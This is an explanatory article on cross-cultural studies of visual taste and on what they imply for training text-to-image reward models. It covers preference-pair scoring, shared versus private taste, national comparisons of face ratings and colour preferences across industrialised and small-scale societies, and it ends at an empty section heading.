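# Cross-cultural research on visual taste and what it means for training reward models

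## How a reward model learns taste from people's judgments

Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many different pictures can fit the same prompt, and people like some of them far more than others. To steer generators towards the pictures people like, developers train a second program, called a reward model, on human judgments. It takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the image. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward.

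Reward models are now a routine part of building image generators. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the generators on LMArena's open-weight leaderboard have been tuned in some way towards human preferences. LMArena is a website where visitors compare the output of competing models. Psychological research can help establish whose preferences those are and how far other people share them.

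### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone types "a small lake in the mountains at sunrise" and a generator returns two images, A and B. Two common ways to collect a judgment are to have the rater score each image on a scale or compare the two. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) fitted a model to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which users write a prompt, see two images, and click the better one or declare a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Each click on a winner yields a preference pair, which consists of two images for the same prompt and a record of which one the rater chose. The people whose judgments go into a dataset are its rater pool.

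Rankings can also be split into pairs. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for the same prompt. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs, and the finished dataset has 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

A reward model's score means different things depending on what the raters were asked. Mannering and colleagues point out that Pick-a-Pic users are told to click the image they "personally prefer", while the ImageReward annotators ranked images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. The same picture can be rated highly under one set of instructions but poorly under the other.

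Most reward models for images turn pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each image a score $r$ and ties the scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If image A has a score of 1.5 and image B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

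Training uses the raters' known choices to estimate the unknown scores. The model starts with guessed scores, and each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training gradually changes the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all the pairs. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A, the total is smallest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Kirstain and colleagues write the probability as $\exp(r_A)/(\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B))$, which is the same formula after dividing top and bottom by $\exp(r_A)$. For a tie, their training target is a probability of one half for each image.

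The model computes scores instead of storing them, so it can score images that nobody has rated. Kirstain's group built PickScore from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. One half of CLIP turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for the image. The score measures how well the two lists line up. Training on the pairs adjusts both halves so that the images people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

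The formula has no term for the viewer. Image A has the same value for a designer in Lagos and a student in Seoul, and a 73–27 split produces the same gap in scores whether every rater was unsure or two groups firmly disagreed. More elaborate models also leave the viewer out. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with a bell curve to allow for inconsistent labels, but its model calculates the curve's mean and spread from the image and the prompt alone. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) opens with the line "There are a thousand Hamlets in a thousand people's eyes" and criticizes earlier models for reducing preference to a single overall score. Its own model gives separate scores for aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. The four scores still describe the image rather than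 the viewer, and each is trained on an average over three raters.

On new pairs from the app, PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half credit for some ties). Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman, but the judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Xu and colleagues report 65.1% for ImageReward, on a test where random guessing would score 50%. Their annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so the model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator's choice would have.

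### What developers do with the score

Aesthetic scores can be used to choose which images a generator learns from. Schuhmann ran the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor over 2.37 billion captioned images from the web. About 600 million, or a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and the team behind Stable Diffusion V1, a widely used open generator, trained it on those images. Some candidate predictors had matched the human ratings slightly more closely, but Schuhmann kept a simpler one because its top-ranked images looked best to the people building it. Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetic predictor when they gathered photographs for their dataset, keeping the top tenth in each category. Their raters therefore judged photographs that had already been selected for high predicted aesthetic scores.

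Developers also use scores to steer generation. The simplest method is to make many images and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, varying the random starting point and the wording around the prompt. Raters preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

A more lasting method changes the generator itself. Diffusion models, the most common kind, start from random noise and remove it in steps. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps and noticed that after about 30, the ImageReward score of the predicted final picture already separated good results from bad ones. So they stopped at a random step between 30 and 40, scored the predicted picture, and moved each of the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that would raise the score. After this tuning, the generator works without the reward model, and every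 user gets pictures that lean towards the taste of the rater pool.

Finally, developers rank generators by their average score. An older measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and measures how similar they are, not how much people like them. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators themselves and found that average ImageReward scores gave the same order, while the FID order was almost unrelated to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.09). The match is less impressive because the researchers were the judges, but Kirstain and colleagues got a similar result with other judges and nine generators. PickScore's correlation with those people's judgments was 0.92, and FID's was −0.90.

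Mannering and colleagues tested seven scoring models in 2026. One was plain CLIP, which has no training on human preferences and served as a control. The other six were these:

- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues retrained on 583,747 examples from users of their app.
- ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, builds on BLIP, another network for images and text, and learned from their ranked images.
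- MPS, short for Multi-dimensional Preference Score, is the four-score model of Zhang and colleagues, who trained it on a dataset of 918,315 image pairs.
- HPSv2.1 is a 2024 update of Human Preference Score v2, also a retrained CLIP, and the release note in the *HPS v2* code repository credits the new version to "higher quality datasets".
- HPSv3, by Ma and colleagues, swaps CLIP for a larger vision-language model and draws on 1.17 million comparisons.
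- The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores the image without the prompt, and although Mannering and colleagues do not count it as a model of human preference, the ratings behind it are answers to a question about liking.

### Empirical aesthetics and its samples

Long before image generators existed, psychologists were running experiments on how people respond to beauty and art, a field called empirical aesthetics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, the German psychologist Gustav Fechner published the field's first full treatise in 1876. Philosophers had started from general laws, but Fechner wanted an aesthetics "from below" that would collect individual responses and look for laws in them. In his best-known experiment, he asked people which of several rectangles they liked best. They most often chose the one with the proportions of the golden section,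 1 to 1.618, but blue-collar workers liked the square just as much. Later research has not supported a special preference for the golden section, but the field still has the problem that results depend on who is asked.

Psychologists now discuss that problem under the label WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the label for the societies that supply most participants in behavioural research, and argued that results vary substantially between populations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, over 90% of participants come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, with 70% from the United States alone. The label was meant as a warning and makes a poor category, because non-WEIRD societies can have little in common beyond not being WEIRD.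 The encyclopedia entry compares the division to sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins, which groups cobras with robins.

*The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, which compares Western and Indian participants, notes that most earlier samples in research on visual taste came from North America and Western Europe. *Visual and Musical Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* describes the same problem in research on shapes, colours and music, and addresses it by studying 4,835 participants in ten countries. When an older paper reports that "people" prefer some kind of image, it helps to check whether those people were students at a Western university.

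### Three meanings of "universal"

Wider samples help only if researchers are clear about which claim they are testing, because the term "universal taste" is used for at least three different claims.

One possibility is that people everywhere share some visual preferences, such as for rounder shapes over sharper ones. In *Preference for Curved Contours Across Cultures*, Gómez-Puerto, Rosselló and colleagues (2017) briefly showed people in Spain, Mexico and Ghana pairs of photographs of everyday objects, one curved and one angular. Participants chose the curved object 59%, 55% and 58% of the time, respectively, where indifference would give 50%. The preference is small, the analysis rests on 48 people, and about one in six of them chose the angular object more often. The study is still fair evidence that the preference exists outside the West, but with so few people it is much weaker evidence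 that the preference is equally strong everywhere.

The claim that people everywhere rank whole images alike is much stronger than the claim that they like the same features. A reward model that applies one score to every user works only if something close to the stronger claim is true. Suppose everyone in two imaginary towns, Northam and Southam, likes both roundness and symmetry. In Northam, roundness adds 2 to an object's score and symmetry adds 1; in Southam, the values are reversed. A round but lopsided vase then scores one point higher than an angular but symmetrical one in Northam and one point lower in Southam. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 73% of people in Northam and 27% in Southam choose the round vase.

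The remaining claim, that people ought to agree, comes from philosophy. Kant held that someone who calls a thing beautiful "demands the same delight from others", and Hume thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby level with Milton would seem absurd. Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people think this way too. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption with 2,392 people in 19 countries in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*. Each participant described something very beautiful, imagined meeting a person who did not find it beautiful at all, and said whether one of them was correct, both were, or neither. The answers varied between places, but most people did not say that they were right and the other person was wrong. The study measured what people believe, so it doesn't settle whether some taste really is better. Preference pairs can't settle that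 either, because they record only what raters chose.

*Cross-cultural empirical aesthetics* (Che, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the best-known review of the cross-cultural evidence, concludes that people from different cultures rely on the same visual properties when deciding what they like, such as how symmetrical, complex or bright an image is. It attributes this to basic processes of perception and valuation that all humans share with many other animals.

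The same visual feature can matter to people in two cultures who have opposite preferences about it. Gómez-Puerto and colleagues cite a 1995 comparison in which regularity influenced the judgments of both Americans and Nigerians, but the Americans preferred regular forms and the Nigerians tended to prefer irregular ones. When two cultures share a set of features, the same inputs are relevant to a reward model in both places. But each input's effect on the score may differ in direction and size, and the ranking of images depends on both.

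A preference can also be widespread without being inborn. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, warns that even very reliable preferences can come from shared upbringing or exposure. She cites a 2018 study in which four-year-olds and adults both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. The researchers suggested that years of seeing such patterns might explain the difference. If they are right, people who grow up among different images could come to like different ones, even if their eyesight and attention to symmetry are the same.

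## Measuring how much taste is shared

Two people may rate the same photograph differently because their tastes differ, because one gives high ratings to everything, or because one was distracted and would answer differently tomorrow. A single score per image can capture only what raters have in common, so anyone building a reward model needs to know how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate the same images twice.

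### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose Ana gives a painting 6 points out of 7. The average rating across all paintings and raters is 3. This painting gets one point more than the average painting, and Ana rates everything half a point higher than other people do. That accounts for 4.5 of her 6 points. The remaining 1.5 points probably reflect a real liking for the painting if she gives it another 6 next week, and noise if she gives it 4.5.

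As a formula, the rating that rater $j$ gives image $i$ in session $t$ is

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the popularity of the image, $b_j$ is the generosity of the rater, $c_{ij}$ is that rater's stable extra liking or dislike for that image, and $e_{ijt}$ is error. The method treats these parts as independent, so their variances (how widely each part's values spread) add up to the total variance of the ratings. The variance of $a$ measures shared taste, and the variance of $c$ (rater × image) measures private taste. If each person rates each image only once, $c$ and $e$ appear only as a sum, so no analysis can separate private taste from noise.

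The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this method to facial attractiveness in 2006 and introduced the beholder index, which is private taste as a fraction of private and shared taste together:

$$\text{beholder index} = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_a}$$

An index of 0 means all stable taste is shared, and 1 means it is all private. The index leaves out the rater's generosity, because a generous rater may just use the scale differently. But she may also enjoy the images more, so Hönekopp proposed a second version that counts the variance of $b$ as private taste. He found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgments of faces.

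### Faces and abstract paintings in Vienna

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used Hönekopp's method to compare taste in faces with taste in abstract art. The participants were 95 women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students at the University of Vienna, with no expertise in art. Each woman rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them all again a week later. Before each round she saw every picture for two seconds, which gave her an idea of the range. The researchers had used ratings from earlier participants to choose pictures that varied widely in appeal.

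About half of the women rated the pictures by their own taste. The others had to disregard their own taste and estimate how much people in general would like each picture. The own-taste group produced these variances:

| Source of variance | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 1.179 | 0.460 |
| Rater × image (private taste) | 0.677 | 1.342 |
| Rater | 0.260 | 0.380 |
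| Session, alone or combined with rater or image | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Error | 0.480 | 0.653 |
| Beholder index | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Shared taste was larger than private taste for faces, but for abstract paintings private taste was almost three times as large as shared taste. Counting the rater variance as private raises the index to 0.44 for faces and 0.79 for abstract paintings. It is hard to tell how precise these numbers are, because Leder and colleagues knew of no adequate way to calculate confidence intervals for such variances and gave none. The result for faces is at least close to the 0.37 that Hönekopp found for women judging men.

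The index of 0.74 for paintings is probably near the high end for pictures in general. Leder and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people agreed less about abstract art than about representational art, and less about artworks and buildings than about faces and landscapes. Most prompts ask for representational pictures, so 0.74 would be a poor guess for an image generator's typical output.

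The women who estimated other people's taste had lower indices, 0.27 for faces and 0.68 for paintings. For faces, the image variance rose from 1.179 to 1.432, which suggests that the women had a common idea of what others find attractive. For paintings, the image variance stayed almost the same (0.453), the variance from private taste fell, and the error variance rose from 0.653 to 0.789. Asking raters what most people would like therefore doesn't always make training data more consistent. With abstract paintings, it made the ratings noisier without making the women agree more about which paintings were better.

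### Why Cronbach's alpha hides disagreement

Most studies of this kind report agreement with a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and can be high even when individual raters agree only weakly. For the abstract paintings, alpha was 0.92, although two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2 on average (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship).

The two numbers are compatible because alpha measures the reliability of the average rating. If $k$ raters use the scale with a similar spread and correlate with each other at $\bar r$ on average, then

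$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

If the average correlation between raters is 0.19, alpha is 0.41 for three raters, 0.70 for ten, 0.92 for 47 and 0.98 for 200. The 200 raters agree with each other no more than the three do. Alpha is higher because more of their private tastes and errors cancel out in the average, so another 200 people from the same population would produce nearly the same average.

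Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticize the use of alpha for this reason, and point out that Hönekopp found equal amounts of shared and private taste in ratings with an alpha of 0.95. They suggest comparing the average correlation between raters with the correlation between each rater's own first and second ratings, because people can't be expected to agree with a rater more than she agrees with herself. In Vienna, the women's first and second ratings correlated at 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for paintings. The women were almost as consistent about paintings as about faces, so most of their disagreement about the paintings reflected stable differences in taste.

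The same contrast appears with a much more varied set of pictures. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings for OASIS, a set of photographs made for research on emotion. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.976. Two individual participants' ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average, and some pairs had opposite preferences.

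Averages can also hide differences between images. For *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) asked people for images of disputed or undisputed beauty and collected hundreds of pictures. Participants in the United States then rated them from 1 to 7. Pictures of a bull terrier and a farm had similar average ratings, 3.5 and 3.7, but their standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) were 2.1 and 1.4. Ratings of the farm clustered around the middle, while ratings of the dog peaked at both the low and high ends. Each picture had only 25 raters, and the researchers picked extreme cases, so we can't infer how common such pictures are. The study does show that a beholder index for a whole set of images can poorly describe any one of them.

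### How well a perfect single score could do

Imagine a reward model that has learned shared taste perfectly, so that its score for each image matches the average rating from an unlimited number of people. It would still make mistakes about individuals. Across images, its correlation with one typical person's ratings would be

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a+\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_e}}$$

The rater variance drops out because a generous rater adds the same amount to every image. The own-taste variances from Leder and colleagues give a limit of $\sqrt{1.179/2.336}$, or 0.71, for faces and $\sqrt{0.460/2.455}$, or 0.43, for abstract paintings, although Leder and colleagues did not calculate this limit themselves.

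Developers usually test reward models on pairs, so it is useful to convert these correlations into accuracy. If the scores and ratings are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and a straight line describes the relationship between them), the probability that they put two randomly chosen images in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

That gives about 75% for faces and 64% for paintings, compared with 50% for guessing. The same formula also works for a single rating by another woman from the same group and for a perfect personal score, which includes the viewer's stable private taste and leaves out only the error.

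| Predictor of one person's preferences | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's rating | 67% | 56% |
| Perfect single score | 75% | 64% |
| Perfect personal score | 85% | 83% |

These percentages are calculated from the Vienna variances rather than observed in a test. They assume that a woman would choose between two images in line with her ratings, that pairs are drawn at random from the whole set, and that there are no ties. Real seven-point ratings have many ties, and reward-model test pairs usually show two images generated from the same prompt. The percentages are useful for comparing the rows, but not as benchmark targets.

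A perfect single score predicts a person's choices better than another person's rating does, because it contains no private taste or noise. Matching the rate at which people agree is therefore a fairly low bar for a reward model. The ImageReward annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a correlation of 0.46 between annotators. A perfect single score would then predict about 74% of choices, so ImageReward, at 65.1%, could improve substantially even without personal scores.

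Replacing a perfect single score with a perfect personal one would add about 10 percentage points for faces and 19 for abstract paintings. A developer would have to learn each user's private taste from a limited number of choices, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Adding culture

The Vienna study did not compare cultural groups, so it could not separate culture from private taste. Separating them requires raters from several cultures and one more term in the formula, culture × image. This term is the part of a group's average rating for an image that remains after accounting for the image's overall popularity and how generously the group rates images in general. It would include the disagreement between Northam and Southam about the round vase. Private taste then means an individual's stable departure from their own group's average.

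Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, estimated this term for faces. They analysed about 2.6 million ratings by 11,481 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into 11 world regions. Each person rated 120 faces twice on one of 13 traits, including "attractive", "trustworthy" and "aggressive". On average across the traits, the variance split up as follows:

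| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Face | 10.0% |
| Rater × face | 15.6% |
| Country × face | 0.6% |
| Region × face | 0.5% |
| Rater | 29.1% |
| Country and region, regardless of face | 2.1% |
| Error (the remainder) | about 42% |

The averages mix attractiveness with traits that have little to do with taste, but neither culture × image term exceeded about 1% for any trait, including attractiveness. Hester and colleagues also analysed a second dataset, from 41 countries, after publicly registering their prediction. Country × face came to 0.3% and region × face to 0.4%. In that dataset people rated each face only once, so the researchers could not separate private taste from error.

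The two culture × image terms in the first dataset add up to 1.1% of the total variance. Comparing this with the 10.0% for shared taste is more informative than comparing it with the total, which is mostly error or general generosity and doesn't help to rank faces. If two countries in different regions each had an unlimited number of raters, their average ratings would correlate at about $10.0/(10.0+1.1)$, or 0.90.

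Applying the accuracy formula to these averages gives an accuracy of about 62% for a perfect single score, 63% for a perfect score for the person's country and 71% for a perfect personal score. For first impressions of faces, knowing a rater's country would therefore help much less than knowing the rater. The result may not carry over to clothes, interiors or art, where the examples people grow up with vary more between countries.

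### When countries seem to disagree

Many cross-cultural studies omit the culture × image term and report only the correlation between two countries' average ratings. A low correlation can result from a cultural difference or from having too few raters.

In an invented example, two countries have exactly the same tastes. Five people in each country rate a set of abstract paintings, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.19, whether or not they are from the same country. By the formula for alpha, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.54. The two national averages will also correlate at about 0.54, even though there is no cultural difference.

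The standard correction for unreliability divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the noise in the two averages would allow:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

Here $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the averages in countries A and B. In the example, $0.54/\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.54} = 1$, which correctly shows that the countries share the same ranking. Alpha is the right statistic for $\rho$ because the comparison is between averages. Using the raters' consistency with themselves instead would treat private taste as reliable and make some ordinary disagreement between individuals look like a difference between countries.

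*Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* reports a correlation of 0.623 between African and Scottish observers' judgments of 179 faces, with an alpha above 0.92 in every group. Even if both reliabilities were only 0.92, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to 0.68, so most of the disagreement reflects real differences in how the two groups ranked the faces. The corrected correlation is also lower than the 0.90 implied by the averages of Hester and colleagues. An average over many countries and traits can hide larger differences between two particular groups.

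Individuals can disagree even when the corrected correlation between countries is 1. In the invented example, the countries have identical average tastes, but the tastes of two people chosen at random correlate at only 0.19. A single score would suit many people in each country badly, even though it would suit both countries equally well on average.

### What can distort the comparison

Country is a rough stand-in for culture. Hester and colleagues point out that culture can vary within a country, such as between rural and urban or poor and rich people, and that people move between countries. If villagers and city dwellers in the same country have different tastes, an analysis by country will count much of that difference as private taste. Their participants were also mostly young, and many were undergraduates. The United States and Canada sample had 3,312 people, while the African sample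 had 520, from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Students in different countries may have more similar tastes than their grandparents do, so the small culture × image terms could understate how much taste differs between cultures in whole populations.

People also use rating scales differently. In *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness*, Japanese raters gave moderate ratings with little spread, and American raters gave more extreme ones. Suppose an American rates three images 1, 4 and 7, and a Japanese rater gives the same images 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the images in the same order and average 4, but the gap between their ratings changes from image to image, so the analysis counts it as a difference in taste. Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting each person's average from their ratings and dividing by that person's standard deviation, but this also removes any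 real difference in how strongly people feel. Preference pairs avoid the rating scale, but they don't record whether a choice was easy or close.

Translation can change the meaning of a rating question. The German word *schön* can mean "beautiful", but it also describes a nice weekend, so German and English speakers may have different standards in mind. Hester and colleagues gave participants dictionary definitions for 12 of the 13 traits. When they grouped people by language instead of by country and region, the differences between groups were still small. This eases the concern about translation for impressions of faces, but it doesn't test words for beauty in art or scenery.

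Agreement also depends on the trait being judged. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared judgment outweighed private judgment for masculinity, and the reverse for trustworthiness. So if translating a question changes it from one about something people can see to one about something they have to infer, the translation alone could lower agreement.

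The question raters are asked can change the ranking, even within one language. In Vienna, the own-taste and others'-taste groups' average ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.64, or about 0.70 after correction for unreliability. The corrected correlation is close to the one for African and Scottish judgments of faces, although both Vienna groups came from the same student population. The two Vienna questions differed more than a question and its careful translation would, but the result is a good reason to check that raters in every country received the same instructions.

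The choice of images affects every number in this kind of analysis. If the images are all about equally appealing, there is little shared taste to measure, and private taste makes up a larger part of the remaining variation. Suppose the Vienna researchers had used only faces of middling attractiveness, halving the spread in popularity. Everyone's opinion of each face would be the same, but the image variance would fall to a quarter, from 1.179 to 0.295. If the variance from private taste and error stayed the same, the beholder index would rise from 0.36 to 0.70, and the accuracy of a perfect single score would fall from 75% to 65%.

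Image datasets often have a narrow range of appeal for practical reasons. Ma and colleagues preselected photographs for HPSv3 by predicted aesthetic score, and raters would probably disagree more about these than about photographs from the full collection. Comparing how much raters agree in two countries, or on two datasets, is therefore informative only if the images are the same or have a similar range of appeal.

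## Colour and simple shapes

Generating images from a formula lets researchers show raters in every country the same range of images. Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) did this with rectangles, curved lines and pairs of colours in *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, the fuller version of the ten-country study mentioned earlier, *Visual and Musical Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*. People don't ask image generators for stimuli this simple, but using them makes it easier to find out which features people in different countries agree about.

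### Test patterns in ten countries

The researchers recruited 4,835 people through an online panel. All of them lived in the country where they were born, and the countries included Japan, Nigeria, Mexico, India and Germany. Each participant rated the pleasantness of 80 stimuli from 1 to 7, which took about eight minutes. The study collected 401,403 judgments.

Two random numbers defined each stimulus. For a rectangle, they were its width and height, each between 20 and 60 pixels. For a line, they were how far its upper and lower parts bulged to the left or right. For a colour pair, they were the two hues, each from anywhere on the colour circle, with lightness and colourfulness fixed. The researchers used random numbers so that they didn't have to choose a few shapes or palettes in advance, which would probably have been ones that Western studies had already singled out.

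The ratings from each country form a map, with the two numbers as its axes and average liking as its height. Lee and colleagues compared these maps for every pair of countries. They also reduced each map to a curve showing how liking depends on the relationship between the two numbers, such as the ratio of width to height, and compared the curves. The average rank correlations between countries were:

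| Stimulus | Whole map | Relationship only |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 (width-to-height ratio) |
| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 (difference between the two bulges) |
| Colour pairs | 0.84 | 0.46 (difference in hue) |

The study also covered music. Countries agreed fairly well about which intervals between simultaneous notes are pleasant (0.78) but much less about melodies (0.38). All these figures come from comparing national averages rather than individuals.

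Squares were the best-liked rectangles. None of the ten countries showed a peak in ratings at the golden section, the most popular proportion in Fechner's experiment, even though the range of shapes included it. People also liked wide rectangles slightly more than tall ones with the same proportions (0.27 against 0.17 standard deviations above the average rating), and did so in every country. Ratings in South Korea had extra peaks at about 4:3 and 3:2. These proportions are common in screens and picture frames, and Lee and colleagues suggest that familiarity made them appealing.

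Among the lines, people most liked S-shapes with even curves and single bulges to one side. Japan was the only country where people preferred straight lines. In France, straight lines were the least popular. Japan and South Korea had similar maps across the kinds of stimuli, but the European countries and the United States did not form a group. These data therefore give developers little support for using one group score for "the West".

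### Agreement on colours, disagreement on combinations

The two correlations for colour pairs, 0.84 and 0.46, measure different things, so they don't conflict. People in most countries liked pairs with a bluish colour and disliked pairs with a dark sandy one, whatever the other colour was. These shared preferences for individual colours produce the high correlation between the maps, 0.84.

It has no effect on the hue-difference curve. Suppose people rate a pair by adding up how much they like each colour:

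$$r(h_1,h_2)=f(h_1)+f(h_2)$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two hues and $f$ is the liking for a single hue. Among all pairs whose hues are 90° apart, every hue appears equally often, so the average rating is twice the average of $f$. The same is true at 10° or 180°, so the curve is flat however much people like blue. Any bumps come from liking or disliking the combination itself, or from noise.

Liking generally fell as the hues of two colours moved apart on the colour circle, with a dip at a difference of about 30°, where the colours are similar but look slightly mismatched. In several countries, liking peaked near 45° and 135°. Only the American and French participants favoured complementary colours, which lie opposite each other on the circle and are traditionally considered harmonious.

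The study gives good evidence that people in these countries like similar colours and much weaker evidence that they like similar combinations. It's harder to say how much of the disagreement about combinations is cultural, because Lee and colleagues found that the kinds of stimuli with low agreement between countries generally had low reliability within countries too. They suggest that people may judge these stimuli less consistently or have more varied individual tastes. The paper doesn't correct the correlations between countries for this unreliability.

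Participants also used their own screens. They had to pass a colour-blindness test, turn off night mode and check their brightness, but these steps control colour less well than a calibrated monitor would. A more serious limitation is that everyone in an online panel has access to global media. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment in small-scale societies, where exposure to the same media would be a less likely explanation for a shared liking for blue.

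### Blue outside industrialised societies

Taylor, Clifford and Franklin (2013) had already tested single colours in one such society for *Color Preferences Are Not Universal*. They studied the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in northern Namibia, most of whose villages have no electricity and few manufactured objects. The researchers set up a calibrated monitor in a blacked-out tent, powered it with a generator, and showed 38 adults 24 colours (eight hues, each in saturated, light and dark versions). Participants rated each colour from 0 to 10, and those who did not use numbers showed their liking with up to ten white sticks. To check that participants understood the task, the researchers also asked them to rate animals such as cows and scorpions.

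The Himba ratings were very different from those of 42 British students who had rated the same 24 colours, and the two groups' averages correlated at only 0.35. The British ratings peaked at blue and dipped at yellow-green. The Himba gave saturated green an average of 5.3, saturated blue 3.4 and light blue 2.1. They liked vivid reds, oranges, yellows and greens, and gave low ratings to the light and dark versions of the same hues. Chroma, a measure of how far a colour is from grey, explained about half of the variation in Himba preferences and almost none in British ones.

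The Himba result also shows that an experiment varying only hue can miss a group that cares mainly about how vivid a colour is. Lee and colleagues held colourfulness constant, so their design could not have detected such a group.

Sorokowski, Sorokowska and Witzel (2014), in *Sex differences in color preferences transcend extreme differences in culture and ecology*, objected to the use of a monitor to test colour preferences. A screen emits light, while most colours in nature come from light reflected off surfaces. People who had never seen a screen might have been fascinated by the most luminous colours. The researchers therefore asked people to point to their favourite colour on a printed wheel of 12. They compared 200 residents of the Polish city of Wrocław with 108 Yali, who live in remote mountain villages in Papua, Indonesia.

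Random choices would have given each of the 12 colours about 8.3%. Blue was the most popular colour among the Poles, at 17.5%, while the Yali favoured red (15.7%) and yellow (14.8%). The two groups' choices correlated at only 0.11 across the colours. The Yali preferences were not strong, since 15.7% is only 17 people. But the study didn't use a screen, so screen effects can't explain why the Yali showed no preference for blue.

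Another team later used the same wheel with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. *Similarities in color preferences between women and men* reports that green was the favourite among 94 participants, and that the Hadza's choices differed significantly from those of the Polish and Yali participants. Asking for the least-liked colour worked less well, as sixteen people refused to choose one, mostly because they disliked all the remaining colours, and the answers were not the reverse of the favourites. The researchers suspect that the idea of a "least preferred colour" may not translate well.

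Sex differences in colour preference also varied between cultures. Among Yali and Polish participants, women chose red more often than men did, and men chose blue more often. The pattern of sex differences across colours was nearly the same in both groups (a correlation of 0.93). Hadza men and women, however, had almost the same favourites.

Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural Components of Sex Differences in Color Preference*, studied children aged 4 to 11 in Brisbane, Australia, and in three small-scale societies in Peru, Vanuatu and the Republic of Congo. Each child chose between a pink or red option and a blue one five times. Random choice would give 2.5 pink or red choices on average. In the small-scale societies, the averages for boys and girls ranged from 2.15 to 2.78, and none differed significantly from chance. Brisbane girls averaged 2.84, also close to chance,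 but Brisbane boys averaged only 1.14. The well-known sex difference therefore came mainly from the Brisbane boys avoiding pink. The children tended to prefer pale blue to pink when offered those two, so the result doesn't rule out some liking for blue.

Liking for blue is common in industrialised countries, but the Himba, the Yali and the Hadza did not share it, and each group had different favourites. The ten-country result is more relevant to a developer whose users are all online, but it doesn't show that liking blue is a fixed feature of human vision. If the preference is learned, it could change in the next generation.

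### Do people like the colours of things they like?

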